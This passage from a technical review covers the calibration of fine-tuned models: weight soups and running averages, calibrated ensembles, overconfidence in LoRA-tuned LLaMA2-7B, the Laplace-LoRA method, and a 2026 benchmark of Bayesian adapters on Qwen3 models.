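The formula explains when a soup will be about as accurate as an ensemble, but not why soups are worse calibrated. It was tested using the $\beta$ that gave each soup the lowest loss on each test set, which largely removes any general overconfidence before the soup is compared with the ensemble. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the formula predicted differences in error rate far less well.

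### Running averages along one training run

One can also average the weights that a model passes through in a single run. An exponential moving average updates a second set of weights $\mu$ after every training step:

$$\mu_t = \beta\,\mu_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t .$$

Here $\beta$ is a number slightly below 1 that sets how slowly the influence of old weights on the average decays. It is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the formula for soups. One version in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* starts $\mu$ at zero and corrects for this by dividing by $1-\beta^T$ after $T$ steps, so the result contains only weights from the fine-tuning run. Another version starts $\mu$ at the pretrained weights, which make up a share $\beta^T$ of the final average. This is exactly WiSE-FT with $\alpha = 1-\beta^T$, applied to the average of the run instead of its last step.

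The pretrained weights' share of the average depends strongly on $\beta$. Fine-tuning on ImageNet for ten epochs with 512 images per step takes about 25,000 steps, after which the pretrained weights make up 78% of the average with $\beta = 0.99999$, 8% with 0.9999, and practically none of it with 0.999. In the experiments, varying $\beta$ in this version traced the same curve of ImageNet accuracy against accuracy under shift as varying $\alpha$ in WiSE-FT. Interpolating a running average with the pretrained model afterwards could improve accuracy under shift further.

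*Model soups* also found that averaging along the run raised accuracy, but neither it nor these experiments measured the effect on ECE. A running average that keeps a large share of the pretrained weights should behave like WiSE-FT. One that covers only the last part of a run averages models that are about equally confident, so it may improve calibration as little as a soup of different seeds does. CaRot uses its running average as a teacher whose probabilities the model learns to match, so its large reduction in ECE is not evidence that averaged weights are themselves well calibrated.

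### Calibrating two models before averaging their outputs

Models with different architectures can't have their weights averaged, but it is still possible to run both and average their probabilities. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, studied this for pairs of a standard model, which is more accurate in-distribution, and a robust model, which is more accurate under shift. In several of the pairs, the standard model came from full fine-tuning and the robust one from linear probing on the same pretrained network. For ImageNet, the robust model was CLIP without fine-tuning.

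Before averaging the models' probabilities, they fitted a separate temperature for each model so that its mean confidence equalled its accuracy on held-out in-distribution data. Without this step, an overconfident model would dominate the average. Multiplying all of a model's logits by a very large number doesn't change its answers, but if those logits are then averaged with another model's, the result will always match the first model's answers, however accurate the second model is. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* similarly fits a temperature on ImageNet for the untuned version of ALIGN, another model trained on images and captions, before averaging its weights.

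The table gives average accuracies over 11 natural shifts, including new animal species, satellite images from other regions and photographs instead of sketches.

| Model | In-distribution accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| Robust | 86.8 | 72.3 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3 | 74.5 |

The ensemble beat both its members on average, and it matched or beat the better one on 10 of the 11 shifts. On three artificial shifts, its accuracy averaged about 75%, between the standard model's 61% and the robust model's 83%. In one of these, most waterbirds in the training data appear in front of water, and the test data reverses this pattern. When a misleading cue makes the standard model wrong more often than right, averaging brings some of its errors into the ensemble.

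Over all 14 shifts, the calibrated ensemble had an accuracy of 74.7% on shifted data, compared with 73.1% without temperature scaling. Choosing the models' shares in the ensemble by in-distribution accuracy gave only 72.1%. This supports the suspicion that in-distribution accuracy is also a poor guide to the mixing coefficient in WiSE-FT.

The separate temperatures did not make the two models well calibrated under shift. The standard model's ECE rose from 1.6 points in-distribution to 11.3 on shifted data, and the robust model's rose from 2.3 to 6.8. On shifted data, the standard model could also be more confident than the robust one while being less accurate. The ensemble is probably better calibrated than either, because averaging probabilities can never give a higher mean confidence than the members have on average. If both members are overconfident in every bin, and the ECEs cover the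 same 11 shifts as the accuracies, their mean confidences are 76.5% and 79.1%. The ensemble's mean confidence is then at most 77.8%, so it would exceed the ensemble's accuracy by no more than about 3 points. The ensemble's ECE could still be higher than that if it is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others.

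## Low-rank adapters on LLaMA2-7B, with and without the Laplace approximation

Like an ensemble, Laplace-LoRA averages predictions, but it does so over plausible values of one adapter's weights rather than over several trained models. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues proposed it in 2023 in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* because large language models fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA were often badly overconfident, especially after training on small datasets.

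### Plain LoRA on six datasets

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on six sets of questions with two or four possible answers. They added rank-8 adapters to two kinds of matrices in the attention layers and to the output layer. Each input contained a question and its options, and training raised the probability of the correct answer, which was either a letter or "True" or "False".

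Each training step used 4 questions, so 5,000 steps used 20,000, regardless of dataset size. The model therefore went through BoolQ about twice and the small version of Winogrande, a common-sense test with two options per question, 31 times. The last column of the table is ECE divided by the error rate, which is 100% for a model that is completely sure of every answer.

| Training set | Questions | Passes in 5,000 steps | Error rate (%) | ECE (points) | ECE as share of error rate (%) |
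|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 640 | 31 | 32.6 | 31.2 | 96 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,117 | 18 | 33.7 | 31.0 | 92 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,241 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 13.4 | 88 |
| Winogrande, medium | 2,558 | 7.8 | 26.6 | 23.0 | 86 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 16.1 | 76 |
| BoolQ | 9,430 | 2.1 | 13.9 | 4.0 | 29 |

ECE depends partly on how hard the questions are, but the ratio of ECE to error rate falls steadily from the top of the table to the bottom. On the small Winogrande set, the model got a third of the test questions wrong but was nearly certain of its answers. Assuming the model was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was 98.6% on this set, compared with 90.1% on BoolQ.

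Because every run had the same number of steps, the smallest datasets were also repeated the most, so the table cannot separate the effect of dataset size from that of repetition. The earlier *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) trained LLaMA-13B for 20 passes over every dataset. ECE was 6 points after training on the 8,741 questions of CommonsenseQA, and 28 and 40 points on two parts of MMLU with about 400 training questions each. ECE was about a third of the error rate for CommonsenseQA and about 70% of it for the MMLU sets, even though the MMLU runs had only about 1,000 training steps and the CommonsenseQA run about 5,500. These figures are for ensembles of five adapters, and a single adapter was usually worse. A small dataset therefore leads to more overconfidence even at an equal number of passes.

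Calibration also worsened with more passes through the training data. In a second set of runs, Yang and colleagues held out a fifth of the training questions and kept the checkpoint that was most accurate on them. For the two ARC sets, this was apparently the first checkpoint saved, at 1,000 steps, because averaging it with earlier ones changed none of the results. That is about 4.5 passes through ARC-Challenge and 2.2 through ARC-Easy. ECE was 26.1 points on ARC-Challenge and 8.9 on ARC-Easy, compared with 31.0 and 13.4 after 5,000 steps, and accuracy differed by less than 1.5 points.

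Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, tracked the process in Mistral-7B, with a learning rate at most a tenth as high. After a couple of passes through the training data, the loss on held-out questions and ECE began to rise, but accuracy hardly dropped, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Why freezing the base weights does not prevent this

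The adapters on LLaMA2-7B have roughly 6 million trainable weights. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) cites an estimate that a neural network can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapters could hold about 12 million bits. The right answers to 640 two-option questions amount to 640 bits, and those to all of OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, to about 10,000. The estimate comes from long training on artificial data and is probably too generous here, but even a thousandth of that capacity would be enough to memorise every answer. Thinking Machines also found that LoRA learned small and medium-sized datasets as well as full fine-tuning did.

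Once the adapted model answers the training questions correctly, larger logit differences still reduce the cross-entropy loss, as they do when one trains a head on frozen features. Larger adapter weights can produce these differences. Doubling the matrix $B$ doubles the change $BA$ that the adapter makes to a layer, and freezing $W_0$ does not limit this change. Yang and colleagues also set weight decay to zero, so there was no penalty on large adapter weights.

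Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph found that the default weight decay of 0.01 barely reduced overconfidence. They had to raise it to between 100 and 1,000, on $B$ alone, to get a clear effect, and this often reduced accuracy somewhat. Stopping after one to three passes over the data also lowered ECE in most cases. Trojan and Gebala report a similar trade-off for RoBERTa, where freezing the $A$ matrices lowered both ECE and accuracy. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) recommends a low rank because calibration can get worse when the rank is too high. All of these methods restrict the adapter itself, which seems to be where restrictions need to be applied.

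Training only the output layer does not solve the problem either. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph tried this on LLaMA-13B, again with ensembles, by tuning only the output-layer rows for the answer letters. On the science part of MMLU, ECE was 25 points, compared with 40 for LoRA, but accuracy was only 32%, not much above the 25% expected from guessing. On CommonsenseQA, the two methods had the same ECE, but accuracy was 52%, compared with 83% for LoRA. The original LLaMA-13B, shown three solved examples in its prompt, was well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, although it was often wrong.

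### From one adapter to a distribution of adapters

The first ingredient of Laplace-LoRA is a prior, a statement of which adapter weights are plausible before one has seen any labelled examples. Here each weight is a draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$. An adapter whose weights are all zero leaves the pretrained model as it was, so the prior favours small departures from that model. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data $\mathcal{D}$:

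$$\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \sum_n \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The left-hand side describes the posterior, the distribution of plausible adapter weights $\theta$ after training. Nobody can compute it exactly for millions of weights. The Laplace approximation uses the fact that a smooth curve looks like a parabola near its peak. If the logarithm of a distribution is a parabola with curvature $h$ that peaks at $\hat\theta$, the distribution is a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and variance $1/h$.

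The Gaussian's mean, $\hat\theta$, is the trained adapter. It should be the peak of the posterior, but the adapter was trained without weight decay, so the prior played no part in training. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* therefore treats $\hat\theta$ as the point of maximum likelihood, the weights that fit the data best. On a small dataset, even this may be inaccurate, because once the model gets every training question right, the likelihood has no maximum and the Gaussian is centred wherever training stopped.

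**The curvature.** The prior contributes $\lambda$ and the data contribute the Fisher information $F$. To compute it, one takes the gradient of the log-probability of each possible answer, squares it, and averages over the answers in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. With two answers, a training question whose right answer has probability $p$ contributes

$$p(1-p)\left(\frac{dz}{d\theta}\right)^2,$$

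where $z$ is the logit difference. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.99. Other things being equal, an adapter that is certain about its whole training set thus gets little curvature and a wide Gaussian. This is convenient, because such an adapter is also likely to be the most overconfident.

For 6 million weights, $F$ would be a table of 36 trillion numbers. Yang and colleagues use a Kronecker-factored form, known as KFAC, which ignores the connections between layers and keeps one block per layer:

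$$F_\ell \approx \frac{1}{N}\Bigl(\sum_n a_n a_n^\top\Bigr) \otimes \Bigl(\sum_n \mathbb{E}\bigl[g_n g_n^\top\bigr]\Bigr).$$

Here $a_n$ is the layer's input for training example $n$, and $g_n$ is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's output. The symbol $\otimes$ means that the entry for any two weights is the product of an entry for their inputs and an entry for their outputs. The two adapter matrices $A$ and $B$ count as separate layers. For each, one factor is 8 by 8 and the other is 4,096 by 4,096, as large as the frozen weight matrix that LoRA avoids training. The method therefore keeps only the few most important directions of the large factor and updates them one example at a time. This takes 1 to 5% more memory than LoRA alone and about 1% more training time.

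A version of the Laplace approximation that reduces computation by treating all weights as independent is not good enough. With the prior set from the training data, it raised ECE from 13.4 to 16.6 points on ARC-Easy and from 4.0 to 17.0 points on BoolQ.

**The strength of the prior.** One can set $\lambda$ without held-out data by choosing the value that maximises the model evidence, the probability of the training answers averaged over all the adapters the prior allows. A very strong prior rules out the weights that fit the data, and a very weak one spreads its probability over countless adapters that do not. In the Laplace approximation, with $\hat\theta$ and $F$ held fixed, the best value for $D$ weights that share one $\lambda$ satisfies

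$$\frac{1}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\bigl(\hat\theta_i^2 + \Sigma_{ii}\bigr), \qquad \Sigma = (F+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The prior variance equals the average squared trained weight plus the average remaining uncertainty. An adapter whose weights grew large in training gets a weaker prior, and so more uncertainty.

**The prediction.** With the model linearised around $\hat\theta$, the logits for a new question $x$ have covariance $\Lambda = J\Sigma J^\top$, where $J$ holds their slopes with respect to the adapter weights. Laplace-LoRA averages the softmax probabilities over random draws of the logits,

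$$\tilde f = f_{\hat\theta}(x) + L\xi,$$

where $LL^\top = \Lambda$ and $\xi$ is a list of independent standard normal numbers.

Yang and colleagues also tried faster formulas that ignore the correlations between logits, but these generally did worse. A case with two answers shows why. If both logits rise by 2 in the same draw, the probabilities do not change, but a formula that treats the two increases as independent would count them as uncertainty about the answer.

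### What variance does to confidence

With two answers there is a simple approximation for the averaged probability, which Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use in their proofs. If the logit difference has mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, then

$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}.$$

A mean of 3 gives a confidence of 0.95 if the variance is 0, 0.93 if it is 1 and 0.75 if it is 16. The square root acts as a temperature, which is 1.18 for a variance of 1 and 2.70 for a variance of 16. Unlike a single fitted temperature, it is higher for questions whose answers depend more on adapter weights that the training data left undetermined.

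Averaging never changes the chosen answer in this two-answer approximation, but it can with four answers, so Laplace-LoRA's accuracy differs slightly from plain LoRA's.

Kristiadi and colleagues proved that this kind of averaging limits confidence far from the training data. They studied ReLU networks, whose layers set negative values to zero. Multiplying an input to such a network by ever larger numbers pushes the ordinary confidence toward 100%. With a Gaussian over the weights, the standard deviation of the logit grows along with its mean. If the mean is $3c$ and the standard deviation is $2c$, then as $c$ grows, $z$ approaches 2.4 and confidence levels off at 0.92. Temperature scaling sets no such limit, because $3c$ divided by a fixed number still grows without bound.

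The proof covers only two classes, and the limit it places on confidence can be close to 100%. It concerns inputs multiplied by a large number, which is not how law questions differ from science questions. A limit on confidence also doesn't guarantee calibration.

Laplace-LoRA also does not repair features that fine-tuning has distorted, because it does not change the trained mean weights. The distortion may affect the variance too, since the slopes $J$ come from the fine-tuned network. If an adapter makes the model represent unfamiliar questions much like familiar ones, as full fine-tuning seemed to do in RoBERTa, the slopes will also be similar, and the unfamiliar questions will get no extra variance.

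### Results on the original tasks

The table gives ECE in points for the six in-distribution test sets after 5,000 steps. Last-layer Laplace treats only the adapter on the output layer as uncertain. The ensemble averages three adapters from separate training runs.

| Training and test set | Plain LoRA | Ensemble of three | Last-layer Laplace | Full Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 31.2 | 24.7 | 22.8 | 2.1 |
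| ARC-Challenge | 31.0 | 21.9 | 18.2 | 7.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.4 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 5.4 |
| Winogrande, medium | 23.0 | 17.9 | 22.6 | 7.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 16.1 | 13.3 | 15.8 | 6.4 |
| BoolQ | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

Full Laplace reduces ECE by roughly half or more on every dataset, and accuracy stays within a percentage point of plain LoRA's. The largest reduction is on the small Winogrande set, where the adapter could most easily memorise the training data. Combining three separately trained adapters reduces ECE much less, perhaps because their predictions are all very confident and mostly agree.

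Applying the Laplace approximation to only the last layer has almost no effect on the three largest datasets. When the approximation covers all the adapters, nearly all the variance in the logits comes from those in the lower layers. Limiting uncertainty to the output layer, with a prior set from the training data, gives the logits far too little variance. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian over the last layer is enough to keep confidence below some limit, but their theorem guarantees no more than that.

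The Laplace approximation can leave out most of the layers, however. With Laplace on 8 of the 32 layers, ECE was 6.4 points on the small Winogrande set and 6.3 on OpenBookQA. On ARC-Challenge it was 3.6, and it rose to 7.4 as more layers were included. Extra variance could raise ECE if the model had already become underconfident, but the paper does not give the signed gaps between confidence and accuracy.

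The evidence that the correction can go too far is clearer for Mistral-7B. Laplace-LoRA lowered ECE on four of the six datasets, but raised it from 16.1 to 21.8 points on ARC-Challenge and from 8.5 to 21.6 on ARC-Easy. The error rate on ARC-Easy was only 10.6%, and overconfidence alone cannot raise ECE above the error rate, so the model must have been underconfident on many questions. NLL still improved, from 0.75 to 0.48, because it penalizes a few confident mistakes more than widespread underconfidence. Results on both ARC sets varied a lot between runs, but they show that a prior set from the training data alone can be a poor choice.

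Other methods come closer to matching Laplace-LoRA on RoBERTa. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at test time and averages several predictions, had a lower ECE than full Laplace on three of six tasks with the smaller RoBERTa. In a separate comparison on film reviews, *LoRA-Ensemble* reports that its ensemble had better accuracy and NLL than Laplace-LoRA and was more than ten times faster at test time. Laplace-LoRA had a marginally lower ECE.

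### Questions from other sources

To test calibration under distribution shift, Yang and colleagues took the model trained on OpenBookQA for 5,000 steps and gave it questions from other datasets. The ARC questions are also about school science, so the shift is fairly small. The other four sets come from MMLU, whose exam questions are much further from the training data.

| Test set | Accuracy, plain LoRA (%) | ECE, plain LoRA (points) | ECE, last-layer Laplace (points) | ECE, full Laplace (points) |
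|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 67.9 | 22.2 | 21.3 | 8.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.7 | 15.8 | 14.8 | 6.2 |
| Computer science | 42.0 | 34.2 | 30.3 | 15.8 |
| Engineering | 41.2 | 38.4 | 39.7 | 25.5 |
| Law | 37.4 | 35.2 | 33.6 | 24.7 |
| Health | 48.3 | 34.2 | 33.5 | 17.9 |

Full Laplace lowers ECE by 10 to 18 points. The Laplace results are reported with zero spread, so they probably come from a single run, but the reductions are several times larger than the variation between runs of plain LoRA. Accuracy changes by at most 3 points, so the lower ECE comes mainly from lower confidence.

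The Laplace approximation does not come close to fixing overconfidence on MMLU. If the models were overconfident in every bin, mean confidence on the law questions was about 73% with plain LoRA and 62% with full Laplace, but only 37% of the answers were right. The reduction of about 11 points on law is hardly larger than the smallest reduction consistent with the results on OpenBookQA itself, which is between 9 and 10 points. Confidence should have fallen considerably more on the law questions because they were less familiar. The variance does depend on the input, but apparently it does not increase enough on unfamiliar questions.

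### Temperature scaling under the same shift

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues compare the Laplace approximation with temperature scaling, which is the fairest test of an input-dependent correction. They trained on 80% of OpenBookQA, chose the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the remaining 20%, and used that same 20% to fit the temperature and the strength of the Laplace prior. The figures are again ECE in points.

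| Test set | Plain LoRA | Temperature scaling | Average of checkpoints | Last-layer Laplace | Full Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12.2 | 9.4 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Computer science | 22.0 | 16.4 | 17.4 | 12.6 | 14.5 |
| Engineering | 20.7 | 16.1 | 15.9 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| Law | 28.4 | 22.7 | 25.8 | 15.7 | 23.9 |
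| Health | 23.2 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 15.3 | 17.6 |

The choice of checkpoint alone made a large difference. On engineering, plain LoRA had an ECE of 20.7 points, compared with 38.4 in the first test, and was 3 points more accurate. Its ECE was also lower than the 25.5 points that full Laplace achieved on the model trained for 5,000 steps. On the other sets, plain LoRA's ECE was 7 to 12 points lower than in the first test, with about the same accuracy. Choosing the checkpoint with a held-out set could therefore have avoided much of the overconfidence that Laplace-LoRA corrected in the first test.

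Full Laplace has a lower ECE than temperature scaling on the two ARC sets and on MMLU computer science and engineering, and a slightly higher one on MMLU law and health. Temperature scaling's MMLU results vary by about 5 or 6 points between runs, so none of the four MMLU differences means much. Averaging the probabilities of the last three checkpoints, which requires no Bayesian calculation or extra training, gives an ECE within 4 points of full Laplace's on every dataset.

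Last-layer Laplace, which had been nearly useless before, is the best method on all four MMLU sets. Only the checkpoint and the way of setting the prior had changed. Fitting the prior to held-out answers lets it become weak enough to give the logits sufficient variance, even if all of that variance has to come from the output layer. Yang and colleagues point out that the result no longer resembles the true Bayesian posterior, in which the output layer is fairly certain and the lower layers are not. Calibration on MMLU was still better with it, by 8 points on law. These figures again come from single runs, and the paper doesn't explain why the less faithful approximation transfers better.

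Later methods learn the uncertainty while they train the adapter. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs about 1.2 times the training resources of LoRA. At least some of these methods are still poorly calibrated with small datasets and large distribution shifts. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports that C-LoRA, a Bayesian adapter, had an ECE of 16.8 points on the small Winogrande set and 4.4 on BoolQ when used with Llama3.1-8B. After training on OpenBookQA, its ECE was 7.1 points on ARC-Challenge but 26.5 on chemistry questions and 30.3 on physics.

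## A 2026 benchmark of Bayesian adapters on Qwen3 models

Yang and colleagues tested Laplace-LoRA mainly on LLaMA2-7B, and most later work on Bayesian adapters used the same tests. In June 2026, Colin Samplawski and colleagues at SRI International published a benchmark, *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, that compares the main methods on newer models and other kinds of distribution shift. It uses Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL models, which also take images, with 2 to 8 billion. As in Yang and colleagues' runs, every adapter in the main tests has rank 8 and trains for 5,000 steps. Results are averages over four random seeds. Nearly every comparison includes temperature scaling, which earlier work on Bayesian adapters often left out or put in an appendix.

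### Three alternatives to Laplace-LoRA

BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by Backprop, 2024) learns the uncertainty of the adapter weights during training, not afterwards as Laplace-LoRA does. Each weight in the matrix $A$ has a mean and a standard deviation, and every training step draws new weights from these distributions. The loss is

$$-\log P(\mathcal{D} \mid W) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(A)\,\Vert\,P(A)\bigr),$$

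where the second term penalises the learned distribution $q(A)$ for straying from a standard Gaussian and so keeps the standard deviations from shrinking to zero. The adapter has to answer correctly despite the noise in its own weights. BLoB can therefore change the mean weights too, which Laplace-LoRA cannot.

ScalaBL (2025) also learns its uncertainty during training, but only for a short vector $s$ between the two adapter matrices, so the update becomes $B\,\text{diag}(s)\,A$. At rank 8, it needs eight standard deviations per layer, while BLoB needs 32,768 for a layer with 4,096 inputs.

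*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces training-free Bayesianization (TFB). Like Laplace-LoRA, TFB starts from a finished adapter, but unlike Laplace-LoRA, it computes no curvature. It first rewrites $B$ and $A$ as an equivalent pair, so that the noise it will add is equally strong in every direction in which the adapter can change a layer's output. It then adds Gaussian noise of one overall strength to all the adapted layers and searches for the largest strength that keeps the NLL on a chosen dataset, usually the training set, within 0.3% of its original value. The 0.3% is a rule of thumb, and Shi and colleagues note that an overfitted adapter can usually take a larger tolerance.

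All three methods average the probabilities from ten draws of the weights at test time.

### Little to learn on the old test sets

The main criticism in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* is that modern models can already answer most of the science questions in the datasets that earlier papers used, so they learn little from fine-tuning on them. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter models before and after plain LoRA.

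| Dataset | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 91.2 | 91.8 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Winogrande, small | 51.1 | 76.0 | 1.66 | 2.61 |
| SLAKE (medical images) | 78.9 | 89.2 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) | 50.2 | 51.3 | 1.75 | 4.76 |
| Circuit Logic | 38.7 | 84.2 | 2.01 | 0.29 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA (matching formulas to plots) | 67.3 | 96.6 | 1.92 | 0.09 |

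Training raises accuracy on ARC-Challenge by at most 0.6 points, though the detailed results list 91.2% after training, which would mean no gain. A Bayesian adapter tested there mostly corrects the confidence of a model that has learned almost nothing new, and temperature scaling can do that with a single parameter.

On small Winogrande, accuracy rises from chance to 76%, but the model is so confident in its remaining mistakes that NLL increases by more than half. This doesn't happen on Circuit Logic or SymbolicRegressionQA, which have 10,000 training examples each, compared with 640 for small Winogrande. On those two datasets, plain LoRA has an in-distribution ECE of only 2 or 3 points.

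### Results without a shift

On OpenBookQA, plain LoRA's ECE falls from 20.9 points for the smallest Qwen3 model to 4.6 for the largest. Temperature scaling brings these down to 5.6 and 3.1, BLoB to 5.2 and 2.5, and ScalaBL to 4.6 and 1.8. The differences between the three methods are mostly about as large as the variation between seeds. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who only wants a calibrated classifier is probably better off collecting a validation set and fitting a temperature.

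Winogrande has nested training sets of different sizes, which makes it possible to test how the benefit depends on the amount of data. The table gives ECE in points for Qwen3-8B.

| Training questions | Plain LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | ScalaBL | TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 26.4 | 13.2 | 17.7 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 23.1 |
| 640 | 22.7 | 12.6 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 12.5 | 19.9 |
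| 2,558 | 17.0 | 10.3 | 9.9 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 14.0 |
| 10,234 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 4.1 |

BLoB lowers ECE by 14 points with 160 training questions and by less than 2 with 10,234. As with LLaMA2-7B, the smallest set was also repeated the most (125 passes, compared with about two for the largest), so having more data may not be the only reason the reduction is smaller.

Temperature scaling was probably at a disadvantage in this table, where it looks weak. The benchmark fits the temperature on 30,164 questions that appear only in Winogrande's largest training set. With 10,234 training questions, the fitted temperature made NLL on the test set worse for all five model sizes, for example from 0.70 to 0.75 for the smallest. That should rarely happen when the temperature is fitted on 30,000 questions of the same kind as the test questions. The validation questions are probably easier than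 the test questions, which would make the fitted temperature too low. The comparison is also odd because anyone with 30,000 labelled questions would train on them instead of on 160.

A model that has learned nothing can also have a low ECE on Winogrande. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 640 questions, BLoB has an ECE of 1.6 points, against 40.1 for plain LoRA. But BLoB's accuracy is only 50.1%, compared with 57.4% for plain LoRA. That accuracy and BLoB's NLL of 0.694 are about what random guessing would give.

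Laplace-LoRA is the least consistent method in the benchmark. On ARC-Easy, its ECE grows with model size, from 5.0 points to 15.9, 31.7, 35.1 and 40.8, while plain LoRA's falls from 16.8 to 1.7. The largest model is 97.2% accurate, so its mean confidence must be around 60%. Yang and colleagues saw a milder form of this underconfidence with Mistral-7B on the same dataset. One possible reason is that the method gives a very wide Gaussian to an adapter that assigns probabilities near 1 to its training answers. Another is that Samplawski and colleagues copied each method's settings from its original code, and those for Laplace-LoRA may not suit Qwen3.

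Laplace-LoRA also uses far more memory than the others when making predictions, and the gap widens with model size. BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB process their draws one after another, so they need no more memory than plain LoRA, but they take much longer because each draw requires a full pass through the network.

### Medical images with added noise

SLAKE consists of yes/no questions about radiology images. For the first shift test, Samplawski and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on clean images and tested it on images with random noise added, with a standard deviation of up to 128 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. As the noise increased, accuracy fell and NLL rose for every method.

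At the highest noise level, the benchmark also measured the entropy of predictions on wrongly answered questions. Entropy is highest when yes and no are equally likely and zero when the model is certain. Plain LoRA had low entropy on its mistakes, whereas Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB were much less certain. Temperature scaling was competitive with these Bayesian adapters, so the test shows no clear advantage for them.

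Higher entropy on wrong answers also doesn't show that a model is better calibrated. Suppose two models each get 70% of the noisy questions right. One gives every answer a confidence of 70%, so it is perfectly calibrated, and its entropy on mistakes is 0.61. The other gives every answer 60%, which raises its entropy on mistakes to 0.67 but makes it underconfident by 10 points. Comparing their calibration would also require their confidence on correct answers, or ECE on the noisy images, and the benchmark plots neither.

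On the clean images, the 8-billion-parameter model has an ECE of 10.0 points with plain LoRA, 3.2 with temperature scaling, 3.7 with ScalaBL, 4.9 with BLoB, 8.1 with TFB and 10.9 with Laplace-LoRA. The order differs for the 2-billion-parameter model, which has an ECE of about 4 points with ScalaBL, Laplace-LoRA or BLoB and 5.3 with temperature scaling.

### Logic circuits in another notation

In the Circuit Logic task, a model receives a circuit drawn in text characters and the circuit's inputs, and must determine whether the output is true or false. The same circuit can be written as a logical formula. The second shift test trains models on one notation and tests them on the other, so only the problem's appearance changes. The table gives plain LoRA's accuracy and each method's ECE on the new notation.

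| Model and direction | Accuracy, plain LoRA (%) | Plain LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | ScalaBL | TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, circuits to formulas | 83.1 | 9.2 | 8.7 | 13.4 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 10.2 |
| 1.7B, circuits to formulas | 78.4 | 14.3 | 13.4 | 16.9 | 14.9 | 11.4 | 6.1 |
| 4B, circuits to formulas | 66.0 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 18.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 3.5 |
| 8B, circuits to formulas | 82.3 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 15.4 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
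| 0.6B, formulas to circuits | 62.5 | 12.6 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 7.9 | 12.8 | 3.3 |
| 1.7B, formulas to circuits | 60.6 | 9.0 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| 4B, formulas to circuits | 61.3 | 26.6 | 29.3 | 23.8 | 21.4 | 22.2 | 6.4 |
| 8B, formulas to circuits | 64.5 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 9.2 | 14.5 | 15.6 | 3.6 |

Temperature scaling barely helps here on average. Its ECE over the eight cases is 14.1 points, the same as plain LoRA's. Plain LoRA was already well calibrated in the notation it trained on, with an ECE of 2 to 3 points, so the fitted temperature must have been close to 1. The learned input-dependent methods don't reliably do better, although they should have an advantage in this situation. BLoB beats temperature scaling in four of the eight cases, and ScalaBL and Laplace-LoRA in three each.

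BLoB's best result was with the 4-billion-parameter model going from circuits to formulas, where it also raised accuracy from 66% to 80%. With the 8-billion-parameter model going from formulas to circuits, it was 9.5 points more accurate than plain LoRA but had a higher ECE.

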